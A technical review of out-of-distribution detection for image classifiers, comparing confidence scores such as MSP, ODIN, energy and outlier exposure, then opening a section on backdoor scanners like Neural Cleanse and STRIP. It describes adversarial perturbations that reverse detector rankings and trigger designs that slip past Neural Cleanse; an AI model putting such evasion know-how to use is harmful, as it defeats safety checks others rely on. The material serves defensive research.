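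Temperature scaling can't prevent the effect. With T = 10, the lead has to be ten times as large to give the same MSP, but it still reaches that size at a larger α. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older kind of classifier, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to inputs far from all its stored training examples. Its logits depend on how close an input is to those examples, so they are all close to zero when the input is far away.

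Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore took random noise images and looked for the smallest multiplier that raised each one's MSP to 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

The resulting images mostly had pixel values above the permitted maximum. When Hein and colleagues reduced these values to the maximum, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had an MSP above 95%. With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values in such an image are at the maximum, so it is mostly white with scattered coloured specks. The image is valid, but a camera is unlikely to produce one like it.

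### Why the score still works fairly well

The MSP would be useless as a detector if networks were normally highly confident on unfamiliar images. Pearce and colleagues set out to explain why it works so well. They noted that it typically achieves an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs usually add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

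Pearce and colleagues argued that two-dimensional plots are misleading here. In such a plot, the most obvious way to make an outlier is to move a point further out, which is the kind of change Hein and colleagues studied. An unfamiliar photograph, however, has the same range of pixel values as a familiar one but differs in content. Pearce and colleagues also questioned whether a brightened digit should count as OOD at all.

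Their explanation concerns the last hidden layer, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. This list can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Each class also has an arrow, made up of the weights that produce its logit. Ignoring small constants, the logit is the length of the feature arrow times the length of the class arrow times the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when the feature arrow is long and points in the direction of the class arrow.

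Training tends to give the class arrows similar lengths and spread them out evenly. With three classes, the ideal angle between any two arrows is 120 degrees, and with ten it is about 96 degrees. Pearce and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this arrangement minimises the loss. They also proved that it enlarges an approximation of the region where the MSP is low enough to flag an input as OOD.

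To test this, they trained small networks on three MNIST digit classes and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. In some networks, they fixed the class arrows in uneven arrangements before training. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained arrows had a high AUROC. The arrangement therefore affects OOD detection even when it barely changes accuracy.

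The layers before the last one also matter because they respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or contains them in odd combinations. Its feature arrow therefore tends to be shorter and to point less directly towards any one class. Pearce and colleagues combined both effects in a simplified formula for k classes:

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (k − 1) · exp(−r · (c + 1/(k − 1))))

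Here r is the length of the feature arrow and c is the cosine of its angle to the nearest class arrow. The formula assumes evenly spread class arrows of equal length, and features that point equally far from all the other classes. For a ten-class network it gives:

| Feature length r | Cosine c | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.561 |

Weaker features and a less familiar direction each lower the MSP, and together they lower it considerably.

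In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but had recognisable traces of that digit. This supports the idea that the network filters for familiar features. But Hein and colleagues had found high confidence on almost all of their mostly white noise images, so the filter can fail on valid images without such structure.

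### Features that overlap

Pearce and colleagues then tried to measure why the score fails, separating two situations. In extrapolation, an OOD image produces features unlike those of any training image, but softmax is still confident in that region of feature space. In feature overlap, the OOD image produces nearly the same features as a training image. A better score could detect extrapolation from the last-layer features, but no score that uses only those features can detect complete overlap.

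To tell extrapolation from overlap, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the features of the training images and used it to score how unusual a new image's features were. They attributed any improvement over a softmax score to extrapolation and the remaining errors to overlap. They trained ResNets on each of five datasets, using the other four as OOD data. Their softmax score was entropy, computed after dividing the logits by ten. Its average AUROC was 88.4%, compared with 87.7% for the MSP.

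| Training data | AUROC of the softmax score | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap hurt detection more than extrapolation did, although the reverse was true for digits and clothing. The overlap figures may be too high, because any weakness in the statistical model counts as overlap. The extrapolation figures also include the effect of some ID images that have a low MSP because they are ambiguous.

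Overlap almost disappeared when the researchers used a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on each of five datasets in turn (satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean leaves), again treating the other four as OOD. The MSP averaged 99.0%, and the statistical model 100.0%. A pre-trained network has learned features for many more kinds of object, so it is less likely to give a flower the features of a cat. However, these five datasets are very different, which makes the test much easier than separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

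The findings of Pearce and colleagues are compatible with the theorem because Hein and colleagues proved it for inputs that grow without limit, and Pearce and colleagues measured ordinary images from other datasets. Their study excluded images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

### Images made to raise or lower the score

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already shown that misleading images are easy to produce. They used two methods to search for images that networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST would assign to a class with high confidence. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered images and kept the most successful ones, while gradient ascent calculated how to change each pixel to raise the probability of the chosen class. Both methods produced "fooling images", which people could not recognise but the networks labelled as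 familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

An attacker can also start from an existing image and change it only slightly. Hein and colleagues used PGD to raise the MSP of noise images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 classifier separated real photographs from noise with an AUROC of 82.7% before the attack and 3.5% after it. An AUROC below 50% means the score tends to rank inputs the wrong way round, so here the noise nearly always scored higher than real photographs.

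Much smaller changes are enough to mislead the score on photographs. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its MSP had an AUROC of 94.28%. Fort then altered 128 CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 per pixel value, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, and the AUROC fell to 27.48%.

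Two other scores, which measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, also performed worse under attack. One dropped from 97.98% to 41.33% and the other from 97.11% to 71.84%, making the MSP the least robust of the three. The transformer enlarges each image to 384 by 384 pixels, so an attacker has 442,368 values to adjust, and many tiny changes can add up. Consistent with this, Fort found that lower-resolution images were harder to attack.

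### Why adversarial training does not solve the problem

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, ran a broader test. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value and attacked the detector's score directly, lowering it for ID images, raising it for OOD images, or both. CIFAR-10 was the ID dataset, and they averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. These are the AUROCs for the MSP:

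| Classifier | No attack | ID images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| Adversarially trained, HAT variant | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| Adversarially trained with outliers (ALOE) | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |

The vision transformer went from nearly perfect separation to an almost completely reversed ranking. Attacking both groups is a severe test because it effectively doubles the permitted change, but attacking only the OOD images still lowered the AUROC to 17.2%.

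Standard adversarial training and HAT, a variant designed to lose less accuracy, made the classifiers harder to attack. But their detection was still worse than guessing when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. Their AUROC was also much lower before any attack, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues attributed partly to the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

The weakness remains mainly because adversarial training uses only ID images. It teaches the network to recognise a slightly altered frog as a frog. The loss has no term for a slightly altered teapot, so the network can meet its training objective even if its MSP rises steeply near the teapot. Mirzaei and colleagues later relied on this weakness in TRODO, which they designed to work on adversarially trained classifiers as well.

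Training on perturbed ID images may make the problem worse. Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrated this with a small network trained to separate ID points from OOD points on a plane. When they perturbed only the ID points during training, the network accepted a wider area around them as ID. When they perturbed only the OOD points, the accepted area became tighter. The wider area protects ID points from rejection, but it also means that a smaller perturbation can get an OOD point accepted as ID.

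Adversarial training doesn't fully protect ID images either. It mainly protects the predicted class, so an attacker can still lower the confidence without changing the label. The researchers tested this on OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise. Attacking the labels reduced OSAD's classification accuracy to 41.9%, but its AUROC was still 81.3%. When they attacked the detection score instead, the AUROC fell to 54.4%, while accuracy was 77.7%. Earlier evaluations of OSAD had attacked only the labels, which made the detector look more robust than it was.

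An obvious remedy is to train on perturbed OOD images, as ALOE does by teaching the network to give them equal probabilities for all classes. ALOE had the highest AUROC of the adversarially trained classifiers without an attack, but did slightly worse than HAT when both ID and OOD images were attacked. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that such training works only if the training OOD images closely resemble those the detector will later receive. They got better results with a separate network trained to distinguish ID from OOD features, using real and artificially generated examples. Its AUROC was 94.3% without an attack and 69.3% with both groups attacked.

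Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give low confidence on noise images, including noise perturbed to raise the MSP. The AUROC rose from 3.5% to 99.9% against perturbed noise and from 85.0% to 98.1% against house numbers. It barely changed against the photographs in CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data (85.6% with ordinary training and 85.2% with the new method).

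## 2017 to 2026: corrected scores, large comparisons and a challenge to the aim

Since 2017, researchers have proposed many detectors to replace the MSP. Some compute a different score from the same logits, while others need a classifier trained differently. In large comparisons, no detector is best on every dataset, and near-OOD images remain hard for nearly all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods do not fix the basic problem, because a classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose does not measure whether an input is unfamiliar.

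### ODIN: a high temperature and a small change to the image

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced a detector called ODIN in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a paper they later retitled. ODIN computes the MSP of an ordinary trained classifier using a very high softmax temperature and a slightly altered image.

Guo and colleagues had chosen the temperature T to make probabilities accurate. Liang and colleagues instead wanted to separate ID from OOD images, and in their main example they used T = 1,000. Dividing the logits by such a large number makes them tiny, and exp(z/T) is then almost exactly 1 + z/T. For k classes this gives

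MSP ≈ (1/k) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

where z_max is the top logit and z_mean is the average of all the logits. Every score is now just above 1/k, so none of them saturates at 1. The ranking depends on how far the top logit stands above the average, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the closest rival. Two inputs can therefore change places:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
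| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.403 |
| 8, 6, 0 | 0.881 | 0.441 |

With only two classes, changing the temperature T does not change the order of inputs ranked by MSP, because the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), which rises with the difference d between the two logits for any T.

ODIN also alters each image x before scoring it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p(x))

Here p is the probability of the top class at temperature T, and ε is the size of the change to each pixel value. The change is a single PGD step in the direction that raises the MSP. Liang and colleagues found that it raised the scores of both ID and OOD images but widened the gap between the two groups. The detector uses the altered image, while the classifier still labels the original.

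ODIN cut the false-positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD data. For a CIFAR-100 classifier of the same design, the rate fell from 66.6% to 28.0%. It fell less for a CIFAR-10 classifier of a different design, from 38.9% to 23.4%. Against Gaussian noise, the CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC rose only from 30.5% to 45.9%, so the noise still tended to score higher than real photographs.

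These results came from favourable conditions. Liang and colleagues chose ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images held out from it, but a user could not do this without knowing what unfamiliar inputs to expect. Zhang and colleagues later chose the settings using images from classes that were not in the tests. They also left out some of the resized pictures from the original tests, because visible artefacts made them easy to detect. In their comparison, ODIN did worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 82.9% against 88.0% on near-OOD images and 88.0% against 90.7% on far-OOD images. They also used a different network, so the choice of settings may not explain the whole reversal.

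### Energy and the maximum logit

Two later scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The maximum logit is just the top logit before softmax. The energy combines all the logits:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

With the energy score, a lower energy suggests that an input is in-distribution. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, credits the score to Liu and colleagues (2020).

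The logarithm of the MSP shows how the scores are related:

log MSP = z_max − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)) = z_max + E

Adding 8 to every logit raises z_max by 8 and lowers E by 8. The changes cancel in the MSP but remain visible in the separate scores:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 10 | −10.01 |
| 2, −3, −3 | 0.987 | 2 | −2.01 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.333 | 10 | −11.10 |

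The maximum logit and the energy both mark (2, −3, −3) as less familiar than (10, 5, 5).

For the third input, the network's outputs give strong evidence for three classes at once, so its answer is little better than a guess. The MSP is as low as it can be, which is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. But the maximum logit scores this input like the first one, and the energy ranks it as the most familiar of the three. A score that improves OOD detection can therefore be worse at finding misclassified ID inputs.

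Ray and Srivastava report that Xia and Bouganis observed this trade-off in many detectors that beat the MSP on OOD data. In response, Xia and Bouganis added a second source of information to a softmax-based score, aiming to separate correctly classified ID inputs from OOD inputs without losing the ability to detect misclassifications. The combined score matched or beat the MSP across various datasets and network designs.

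The energy score, which keeps the level of the logits, doesn't cure overconfidence far from the training data either. In the worked example based on the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the logits grew to 21, 13 and −10 as the input moved outwards. The energy there is about −21, so an energy detector would score the input as more familiar than any in the table above.

### Changing how the classifier is trained

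ODIN, energy and the maximum logit all work on an existing classifier. Logit normalisation instead changes the training, to remove the reward for ever larger logits. It was the remedy put forward in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. During training, each set of logits z is replaced by

z / (τ · ‖z‖)

before softmax and the cross-entropy loss. Here ‖z‖ is the length of the list of logits (the square root of the sum of their squares), and τ is a constant chosen beforehand.

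For the logits (2, 1, 0), the length is 2.236, and dividing by it gives (0.894, 0.447, 0). The logits (4, 2, 0) give the same result, so doubling the logits no longer lowers the loss. The network can lower its loss only by changing the proportions between the logits. A small τ is needed because logits of length 1 are too close together for softmax to give any class a high probability. With τ = 1, a three-class network could never give a class a probability above 0.63.

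Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with a different gap in ordinary training, where the loss says nothing about unfamiliar images. The developer collects an auxiliary set of such images and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees one. For an ID image x with correct class y and an auxiliary image x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) − (λ/k) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log pₖ(x′))

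where λ sets the weight of the second part. If a three-class network gives an auxiliary image the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the second part is 3.08 times λ. An even split reduces it to 1.10 times λ, its lowest possible value. Hein and colleagues used a similar approach with noise images, whereas outlier exposure normally uses real photographs.

An even split may be the wrong target for some images. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, give the example of a school bus shown to a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks. A bus resembles a truck, and training the network to give all three classes equal probability discards this useful information. *AOE* replaces the even split with a softened version of the network's own prediction, using a temperature that the network learns during training.

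The change cut the false-positive rate on CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 46.1% for far-OOD images, but only from 30.7% to 30.1% for near-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 13.1% to 10.6% for far-OOD images and from 19.8% to 17.4% for near-OOD images.

### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods under common rules. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for each group of OOD datasets:

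| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Logit normalisation | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

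On ImageNet, the energy score and the maximum logit beat the MSP by more than 4 percentage points on far-OOD images. Their advantage on near-OOD images is less than half a point, if any. On CIFAR-10, all three perform almost equally well. Logit normalisation gives a clear improvement on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it helps only with far-OOD images.

The best method on ImageNet that needed no retraining was ASH, which modifies the network's internal activations before computing the logits. It raised the far-OOD AUROC to 95.7%, over 10 points above the MSP, but the near-OOD AUROC only to 78.2%. On CIFAR-10, its two AUROCs were 75.3% and 78.5%, well below the MSP's. A detector chosen for its ImageNet results could therefore do worse than the MSP on another task.

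Outlier exposure gave the largest near-OOD gains on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100 it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% and the far-OOD AUROC from 77.8% to 81.4%. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that its auxiliary images resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets, even though the two had no classes in common. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC rose only from 83.3% to 84.8%, and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because they could not easily find auxiliary images that didn't overlap with the test data.

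AUROC also hides some differences between scores. In Wan and colleagues' 2026 results on the same benchmark, the MSP is clearly better than energy on CIFAR-10 at the one threshold where false-positive rates are measured. The far-OOD rate is 31.7% for the MSP and 41.7% for energy, although energy has the slightly higher AUROC. On near-OOD images, the rates are 48.2% and 61.3%.

The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers 40 methods on six benchmarks. Two of these add ID images whose appearance has changed, such as blurred photographs and drawings of known objects. A good detector should accept these images. On ImageNet, including them lowered the MSP's AUROC from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD. Most other methods also lost more than 10 points in the near-OOD test.

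Changes not designed for detection sometimes improved it as much as a new score did. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of distorted copies of each image, raised the MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.5%. AugMix combined with ASH reached 82.2%, the best near-OOD result on that dataset in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggested that varied training images make a network less likely to rely on superficial patterns that also occur in OOD images.

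### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of object, but a classifier used in farming or medicine may see only one kind of image. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. It averaged 93.4% accuracy across the five classes. Shah then tested it on flowers as near-OOD images, and on cars and textures as far-OOD images:

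| Method | AUROC, flowers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5% | 48.2% | 77.5% |
| Energy, no retraining | 40.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 82.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| Energy with further training | 95.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Extra class for other images | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The MSP was worse than guessing on flowers and cars, meaning that the network was often more confident about a car than about a leaf. Replacing the MSP with energy hardly helped. The last three methods used 1,600 auxiliary photographs during training, which made a large difference even though none of the photographs came from the three test datasets.

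The further training in the fourth row penalises ID images whose energy is above one limit and auxiliary images whose energy is below a second, higher limit. This directly pushes the two groups' energies apart, but it reduced average accuracy from 93.4% to 92.3%.

The task probably contributed to the almost perfect result for an extra class. Apple leaves look alike and very unlike most other photographs, so the network can learn the difference from a broad set of other images. Shah treated the extra-class method as an approximate upper limit because it relies on labelled OOD examples.

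Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, found a similar weakness across eight collections, including tissue slides, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses. For each one, they left some classes out of training and used them as near-OOD images. Their far-OOD images came from unrelated collections. They also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, taking into account how much the features normally vary in each direction. These are the average AUROCs:

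| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Energy | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features from DINOv2 | 62.3% | 99.6% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the far-OOD failures to what the training images have in common. All tissue slides share a certain look, which can't help the network tell one tissue type from another, so training tends to suppress information about it. A satellite image may then produce features much like those of a tissue slide, even though a person would see the difference at once.

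DINOv2, a large network trained without labels on many kinds of image, keeps this information and almost always detects a change of subject. But it is bad at detecting left-out classes because it has not learned fine distinctions, such as those between types of tissue.

To combine the two strengths, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier to predict part of DINOv2's features as well as the correct labels. At a threshold that caught 95% of far-OOD images, the share of ID images wrongly flagged fell from 51.3% to 42.2% for the MSP and from 25.6% to 13.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. When the OOD images came from left-out classes, the MSP still wrongly flagged 66.7% of ID images after the extra training, and the Mahalanobis distance 59.1%.

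### Maximum concept matching

The MSP has a close counterpart for models that link images with text. OpenAI trained CLIP, the best known of these models, to match images with their captions. CLIP turns each image and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how well they match. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the one whose cosine similarity to the image is highest.

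Maximum concept matching, proposed by Ming and colleagues in 2022, applies softmax to these cosines and uses the highest probability as the score:

score = max exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₖ/τ))

Here sᵢ is the cosine for class i and τ is a temperature. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to the MSP, with the cosines in place of logits. The temperature strongly affects the score because the cosines are all small. For cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, the score is 0.356 with τ = 1 and 0.9999 with τ = 0.01.

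In tests on ImageNet, CLIP detected far-OOD images much better than a classifier of the same size trained only on ImageNet, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. The meaning of "OOD" also changes with CLIP, because it was trained on a vast range of images and the user defines the known classes by naming them. An image of a teapot is OOD if the user didn't list "teapot", even if CLIP was trained on thousands of teapot images.

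### A different question from the one intended

Li and colleagues argue that all these detectors measure the wrong thing. An OOD detector should establish whether an input came from a different distribution. Scores based on logits instead measure how unsure the network is about which of its labels to assign, and scores based on features measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. Either kind of score can work when it happens to separate inputs from the two distributions, but Li and colleagues looked for ordinary cases where it doesn't.

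An ID image can get a low MSP because it is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find photographs for which more than one label was valid, and networks' predictions were much less confident for these than for other ID images. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, with an AUROC of only around 60%. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may therefore score as low as a photograph of an object from a class the network wasn't trained on.

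The opposite error occurs when an OOD image contains the features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then tested it on dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its MSPs for dogs overlapped completely with those for trucks. The network could separate cars from trucks without learning how trucks differ from dogs. Larger networks made similar mistakes. An ImageNet classifier's MSP was no better than guessing at detecting pictures of striped textures as OOD.

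Measuring distances between features did not solve this. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of its test images correctly, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of just 53.7%.

To estimate how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. Even with OOD examples, which an ordinary detector doesn't have, the classifier could not fully distinguish ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That is a little too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but the result does suggest that a better formula for the score would not be enough.

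Features that don't distinguish OOD images can also obscure those that do. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect can't tell which combinations to keep.

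### Why modelling the familiar data is not enough

A natural alternative is to drop the classifier and model the training data directly, then flag any input that the model considers improbable. Li and colleagues argue that this also answers a different question. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and a model of the ID data supplies only the bottom half.

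They illustrate this with ID numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD numbers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Flagging the least probable numbers gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging the highest numbers gives 92.1%, the best possible result, because the ratio of OOD to ID probability rises with the number. But that rule depends on knowing that the OOD numbers are centred above 0. If they were centred on −2, it would do worse than guessing.

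The same conflict appeared with real images. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the features of ImageNet photographs and then made it gradually less accurate. It got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images at every step.

### Larger networks, outlier exposure and other remedies

Larger networks with broader training did better in the tests by Li and colleagues. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP's false-positive rate fell from 77.4% with a standard ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, and on textures it fell from 66.2% to 48.0%. The linear classifier trained with OOD examples still had an AUROC below 95% on the largest network's features.

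They also tested 54 networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for the MSP. Among the most accurate networks, the choice of training data mattered more. Detection improved sharply for networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images were taken. These networks had probably seen the test objects during training, so part of the improvement is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

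Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the datasets that contained new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from its auxiliary photographs. Training a network to give low confidence on a wide range of images can also lower its confidence on images it should recognise. The network became less accurate on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, such as blurred or noisy CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of the same classes from other collections. Li and colleagues report a loss of more than 10% across these datasets.

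Adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs worked less reliably for Li and colleagues than in Shah's experiment. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This was a harsh test because it used only two classes as examples of "other".

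Some detection methods involve training several networks, or keeping a range of possible weights for one network, and treating disagreement among the predictions as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The predictions disagree because there is too little training data to determine the weights. With unlimited in-distribution data the disagreement would disappear, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. In an experiment with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, this approach got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as Li and colleagues added training data.

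### The case for a score that finds errors

These results are serious for anyone who wants a general detector of novelty. They are less damaging if the aim is to stop a classifier from acting on wrong answers. A hospital or a farm may not care which distribution an image came from, as long as doubtful cases go to a person. For that purpose, some of the failures in the experiments are not failures at all:

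| Input | Network's answer | MSP | As a test of novelty | As a test for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photograph with two known objects | May be wrong | Low | False alarm | Useful warning |
| Printed digit, after training on handwriting | Right | High | Missed | Rightly accepted |
| Dog, after training on cars and trucks | Wrong | High | Missed | Missed |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want a network to cope with a change of style, such as a move from handwritten to printed digits, not just flag it. This affects how to interpret one of their language experiments, in which they took a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on sentence pairs based on image captions. At the usual threshold, 95.6% of these pairs passed as familiar. But the task and the possible answers were the same as in training, so many of the network's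 confident answers may well have been right.

A high MSP is harder to defend for the dog in the last row, because any answer the network gives is wrong and the high score lets the mistake through. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, Li and colleagues found that a threshold accepting 95% of ID images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. None of the OOD images showed any of the thousand known classes, so each one accepted was an error that the MSP failed to catch. The threshold rejected the remaining third or so, along with the 5% of ID images to which the network gave the lowest MSPs.

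## 2019 to 2023: the first trojan detectors that read a classifier's confidence

High confidence on an unfamiliar image is an error in OOD detection, but from 2019 researchers began to treat unusual confidence as evidence of a trojan. STRIP (2019) flags an image if the classifier stays confident after the image is mixed with others, and MM-BD (2022) looks for a class whose logit can rise unusually far above the rest. Neither applied the MSP to a set of OOD images. Other detectors of the period measured the size of a trigger or how easily a perturbation changed the predicted labels.

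### Neural Cleanse: looking for a small trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, a scanner presented by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a trojaned classifier, a small patch moves almost any image into the target class, while moving every image into some other class normally takes a much larger change. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore works out the smallest patch that would move images into it, then checks whether any of these patches is suspiciously small.

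It describes a patch by a set of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the patch to a clean image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. For each class, the scanner adjusts m and Δ to minimise the classification loss for that class plus λ times the sum of the mask values. It tunes λ so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in the class.

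Neural Cleanse measures the size of a patch by adding up its mask values. Suppose the ten classes of a classifier need patches of size 16, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median size is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that median distance by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, and divides each patch size's distance from 100 by the result. The class with the patch of 16 gets an anomaly index of 84/14.826, or 5.7, and the class with the patch of 80 gets 1.3. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 for an unusually small patch as a sign of a backdoor.

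Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six trojaned classifiers for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean classifiers were all below 2. The scanner was less reliable at identifying the target class. In one face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target and 23 others.

Some backdoors defeat the assumption that one class has an unusually small trigger:

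- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs, the scanner failed once a square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. The limit was about 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for the large face recogniser.
- **Many target classes.** Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers. An all-to-all backdoor leaves no ordinary class for comparison.
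- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** The scanner looks for a patch that works on all images. Wang, Yao and colleagues detected one such backdoor on MNIST by searching every pair of source and target classes, but this multiplies the work by the number of classes.

### STRIP: confidence that survives blending

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an input filter that relies on the strength of a typical trigger. If a trigger works on any image, it should also work when another picture is laid over it. The filter blends each incoming image with, say, 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each blend.

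For each blend, STRIP computes the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

H = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ · log₂ pₖ)

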